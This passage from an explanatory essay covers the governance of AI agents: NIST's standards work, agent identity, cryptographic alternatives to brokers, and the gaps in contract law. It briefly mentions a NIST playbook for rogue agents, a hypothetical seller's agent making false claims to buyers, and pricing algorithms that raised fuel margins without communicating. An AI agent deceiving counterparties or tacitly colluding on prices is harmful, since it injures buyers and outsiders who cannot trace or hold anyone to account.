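The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents. Its standards are voluntary, and it cannot punish a company whose agent misbehaves. NIST launched the project on 17 February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The project's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, sets out a plan to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols, so that agents can act securely for their users and work with each other.

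Much of the work so far has been on identity. The law firm Pillsbury describes a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, and listening sessions for the financial, health care and education sectors. NIST staff have since published a series on the subject, which includes *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

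NIST has also published a playbook for rogue agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. Advice to owners generally has this limit, because a company harmed by another owner's agent can't make that owner follow the advice.

Standards for tracing who gave an agent its instructions are at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, held an exploratory session on the subject at its recent meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that standards groups have worked on delegation and accountability for decades, and that agents make the unsolved parts more urgent.

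Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have also published advice on adopting agents carefully. Reid and colleagues recommend both documents for governing single agents, but neither gives an owner any power over somebody else's agent.

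### Doing without a middleman

A marketplace can solve many of these problems, but its members have to trust it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme, Scaling Trust, that studies how agents with different interests can deal with each other securely without having to trust a marketplace. The programme's director, Alex Obadia, discusses the research in Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026). Reid and colleagues cite Scaling Trust among efforts to build test environments in which agents compete and collaborate.

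Suppose the laptop buyer will pay at most $32,000 and the supplier will accept no less than $30,000. A broker could tell them that a deal is possible, but only if both revealed their limits to the broker. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how two parties can work this out themselves while each keeps its limit secret. Reid and colleagues describe related tools. An agent could prove that it has enough money without revealing its balance, or the two sides could use a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically.

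These tools can protect secrets and enforce promises, but they can't guarantee that the information they are given is true. A proof that the supplier's database lists 40 laptops doesn't show that the supplier has them. A smart contract that released the money only on delivery would have protected the $32,000, though not the $4,200 for rentals. Both sides would still have to trust a middleman, perhaps the courier, to confirm the delivery, but the middleman's job would be much smaller.

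### Are new rules necessary?

Those who think contract and agency law are enough can point to the marketplace version of the laptop case, where the two companies had agreed in advance who would pay for a false statement and so needed no special law for agents. Making owners pay for their agents' mistakes also gives them a reason to prevent more. When Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A business with losses like that would soon restrict its agent. Lawmakers who act early may also regulate the wrong thing. The EU wrote the AI Act before agents were in wide use, and its main oversight duties are now late and poorly suited to agents.

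To sue under contract law, a person has to identify a defendant, and it may not be possible to trace a stranger's agent to one. Contract law also works badly for small losses. If a seller's agent makes the same false claim to 1,000 buyers and each loses $4,200, the total is $4.2 million, yet no single buyer has much reason to sue.

Some harms also have no single cause, or fall on people who never made a deal with the agents' owners. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. These weren't language-model agents, but the case shows how the argument about incentives can fail, because the algorithms' owners profited from the higher prices drivers paid and had no financial reason to fix anything. Competition law mainly prohibits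 agreements, and there may not have been one.

Existing law therefore seems adequate for companies that know each other, provided they write better terms and keep better records. It is much weaker for dealings between strangers and for harm to outsiders. Two fairly narrow rules would help with strangers. An agent that can spend money should have an identifiable owner, and owners should have to keep logs and produce them in a dispute. Neither rule would stop price increases like those at the petrol stations.

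Identifying owners can also compromise their privacy. Flanagan asks what an agent's identity reveals about the person it acts for. If every agent disclosed its owner's name, a shop could record everything a person's agent had asked about. An independent issuer could instead vouch that it knows who the owner is, and reveal the name only in a dispute. Both sides would have to trust the issuer, and according to Reid and colleagues, no widely trusted issuer for agents exists.
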